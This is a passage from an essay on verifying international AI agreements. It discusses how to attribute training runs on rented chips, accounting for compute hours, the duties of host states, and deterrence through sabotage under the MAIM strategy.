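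American intelligence agencies now also state how confident they are. Under a guide they published in 2018, high confidence requires evidence that leaves no reasonable alternative, and low confidence applies when most of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. Agencies can differ in how confident they are of the same claim. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

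Confidence differs from probability. The 91 per cent in the example is a probability, but an analyst should have little confidence in it if the error rates come from a laboratory and real customers are trying to deceive the test. A careful attribution of a training run would also give separate confidence levels for the site, the developer and the state, because "high confidence" in the whole attribution may otherwise mean only that the analysts are sure about the site.

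Governments then began to make accusations jointly. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world the previous June. A joint accusation is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, and each government puts its own reputation at risk. But it may not be much stronger as evidence. If five governments all rely on one intercepted message, they have only one source between them, just as the neocloud and the bank did when they read the same contract.

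Allies can also agree that an incident happened but differ about whom to blame. In July 2021 the United States attributed a campaign against Microsoft's Exchange email servers to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The European Union said only that the hackers had operated from Chinese territory, and urged China not to allow this. The EU's weaker claim needed less proof, and the EU could still make a demand of China.

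### Framing an innocent party

During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disabled some of the organisers' computers. Part of its code matched code used by a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the matching data did not fit the rest of the program, which showed that someone had forged it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

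A developer could frame a rival for a training run by renting chips through a nominee that claims to belong to the rival's group, or by routing its engineers' logins through the rival's country. If the developer wants the model anyway, shifting the blame adds almost no cost, because it already needs a false name on the contract and can use a competitor's. Embarrassing the competitor therefore doesn't have to justify spending $190 million on the run.

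Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warn that employees might invent allegations to collect rewards for informants. They suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm a report.

The best protection against forgery is to look for evidence that is hard to fake. A forger can easily copy a company's letterhead, but it is much harder to make the company pay the bill, send its engineers to work on the run and release the resulting model. Investigators should also ask who else would benefit from the evidence. Before accusing a firm publicly, they can give it a chance to explain, unless this would let it destroy evidence. An innocent firm may be able to show quickly, for example, that it has never owned the subsidiary in question.

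### Must an agreement name the actor?

Some of these problems would disappear if an international agreement did not require anyone to identify the developer. The main dispute about how to design such an agreement is whether it can work without that requirement.

Naming the actor behind a training run matters because the chips stay in State A afterwards, but the developer leaves with the model. Shutting down the data centre does not recover the model, and the developer can rent from another provider the next day. The other parties need a name to know whose model to look for and whom to exclude from further rentals. Penalties also work better against a named party. If State A were always penalised for what its tenants did, a developer in State C would lose little by breaking the rules again.

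Defenders of the other approach reply that inspectors can detect a violation without fully tracing ownership. Harack and colleagues base verification on three things. First, states declare their sites and activities, which gives inspectors specific claims to test. Second, satellites, intelligence and other methods are used to look for anything missing from the declarations. Third, computing power is finite, so the more of its use inspectors can account for, the less is left for a secret run.

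The accounting can be illustrated with a site of 100,000 H100s. In 90 days it has 216 million chip-hours available. Suppose inspectors confirm that permitted jobs used 200 million of them. At the speed assumed for the invented chain, the remaining 16 million could perform:

16 million × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the treaty's limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, this site alone could not have hosted a run above it, whoever the tenants were. But five such sites would together have enough unexplained hours for a run of 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would have to add up these hours across sites and countries or reduce them much further.

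Published designs differ in how they would handle foreign tenants. Harack and colleagues mostly describe one state proving its compliance and another checking it. They regard the workloads that companies and individuals submit to data centres as perhaps the hardest thing to regulate. Under this approach, the host state would have to account for a foreign tenant's job as it would for any other workload. They also propose a neutral data centre in a third country, jointly monitored by both sides. It would routinely have foreign users, but these would be known parties to the agreement, so the proposal would not solve the problem of a hidden tenant.

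Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Inspectors would locate the chips, exclude sites that could not support a large run, and account for the chip-hours at the rest. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be heavily involved in major AI projects, an assumption that fits poorly when a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia. The run would use chip-hours in Malaysia, so a US-China agreement would miss it unless Malaysia joined or China had to declare the computing power its companies rented abroad.

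One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals would work no matter who the tenant is. It would let a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside links would carry enough text to serve users but not the far larger updates that ordinary training requires. A foreign tenant could rent hundreds of these groups and still be unable to train a large model across them efficiently. But the methods that let volunteers train Covenant-72B over the internet were designed for slow links, so inspectors might have to keep lowering the speed limit. MIRI suggests a more durable solution in its 2026 *Summary* of the study, which is to use chips that can run models but cannot train them.

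Baker and colleagues' scheme comes closest to identifying who rents the computing power. States declare the large AI clusters on their territory, and each data centre declares its large users and how much computing they did. Inspectors check that both lists are complete. The scheme would exempt small owners of data from some record-keeping, but would use know-your-customer checks on a sample of them to confirm that they are small. Even a scheme that doesn't name the developer publicly can hardly avoid asking who the customers are.

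How much uncertainty the parties can tolerate is a political choice. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80 per cent of a state's hardware and ask how much the other parties should worry about the rest. If the agreement limits only the very largest runs, the remaining 20 per cent might be too little to matter. A ban on smaller runs would need much better coverage. They also point out that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable.

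The accounting approach is more promising for detecting a violation, since it still works when a contract contains a false name. It offers less guidance on how to respond. Harack and colleagues leave most forms of enforcement outside their scope, and Wasil and colleagues list it as a subject for future research. The parties could detect and stop a run without knowing who the developer was, but they would need a name to punish the developer or track down the model. The technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, while monitoring devices on or near the chips would probably remain open to evasion until engineers had solved several hard problems.

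### Can a host state answer for a tenant it could not identify?

If an agreement avoids naming the developer, someone else must respond to discrepancies in the accounts. The host state is the obvious choice because, as Harack and colleagues observe, it can limit which people and equipment enter a facility on its territory, and can seize the site by force if necessary. State A could therefore stop a run without knowing that the group in State C had ordered it.

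This does not mean State A should be blamed for the run itself. Under general international law, a host's responsibility depends on what it knew and whether it took reasonable steps, and a nominee with genuine papers can deceive a conscientious regulator. A treaty could instead give the host duties that do not depend on identifying the tenant, such as declaring every large site, preserving records and stopping a suspicious job on request. State A would then have breached the treaty if 69 million chip-hours were missing from its accounts. If its accounts were complete and the tenant had lied about its owner, State A would have to help the other parties but would not be at fault.

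Deliberate ignorance should not be a defence. A treaty could discourage it by presuming a breach when a host country refuses to collect or share the required records, as the American rule does with sellers. Poorer countries might lack the inspectors to comply, so the presumption would be fairer if the other parties offered to pay for some.

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly strong responses to ambiguous findings. The other parties would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control. They could then investigate a particular site or organisation more intensively, and later request access to information that is normally confidential. In extreme cases, they could demand that the suspected state shut down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

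Each of these steps could be addressed to the host and the data centre before the developer was identified. A pause is especially useful because it prevents further training while investigators work, but it would interrupt every innocent tenant whose jobs shared the machines. The parties could limit the damage by pausing only the unexplained jobs, if the provider can distinguish them from the rest.

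Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, so that a state cannot get away with a major violation by dividing it into many ambiguous ones. Such penalties are a sensible deterrent between states that deal with each other for decades, but they are harder to justify against a company. A company is either guilty or innocent of a particular breach, and if there is a 50 per cent chance that it is innocent, it has good reason to object to half a fine.

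### Deterrence without proof

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build a superintelligent system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, secretly at first and with open cyberattacks or physical strikes if necessary. Each state would expect this and therefore hold back. The strategy is attractive because intelligence services do not have to convince a court.

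For such a threat to work, a government needs only to believe that a dangerous project is under way and to know where to disrupt it. It can act on an intercepted conversation it could never publish. The largest projects are also hard to keep secret because, by Baker and colleagues' estimate, they tend to involve hundreds of employees. A rival with a few good informants might learn who is behind a run long before anyone traces it through the rental contracts, which is a strong argument for intelligence as a source of warning.

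*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that when victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks cannot tell who attacked them, the risk of escalation between great powers rises. Sabotage of a data centre would create the same uncertainty. If a cluster failed during an important run, its owner would have to decide whether the cause was faulty cooling, a hostile state or a third party hoping to start a conflict between the owner and that state.

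*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, but notes that they are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. Rented computing power makes the first condition harder to meet. OpenAI is publicly known to train in Abilene, whereas a Chinese developer's run in Johor may be one of many jobs in a building that someone else owns. A state that cannot see its rival's projects clearly may strike too early or fail to strike at all.

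*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and security could make secret sabotage increasingly impractical. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The standard of proof would then have to rise, because a government might risk a deniable cyberattack on moderately good evidence but should be close to certain before it fires a missile.

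*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes and the Allied campaign against Nazi Germany's as precedents for sabotage. In the first two cases, the targets belonged to Iran and North Korea themselves. The German case is closer to rented computing power because a Norwegian company owned one of the main targets, a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. But German troops guarded the plant, so the saboteurs had no doubt about who was using its output. Even so, the saboteurs killed Norwegian civilians when they sank a ferry carrying the heavy water.

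In the hypothetical chain, a missile aimed at the group in State C would hit servers in State A that belong to a financing company and may be running work for dozens of other customers. The group would lose its prepaid rent and some weeks of work, but it could continue the run on another provider's chips if its engineers had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere. State A would have good reason to treat the strike as an attack on itself.
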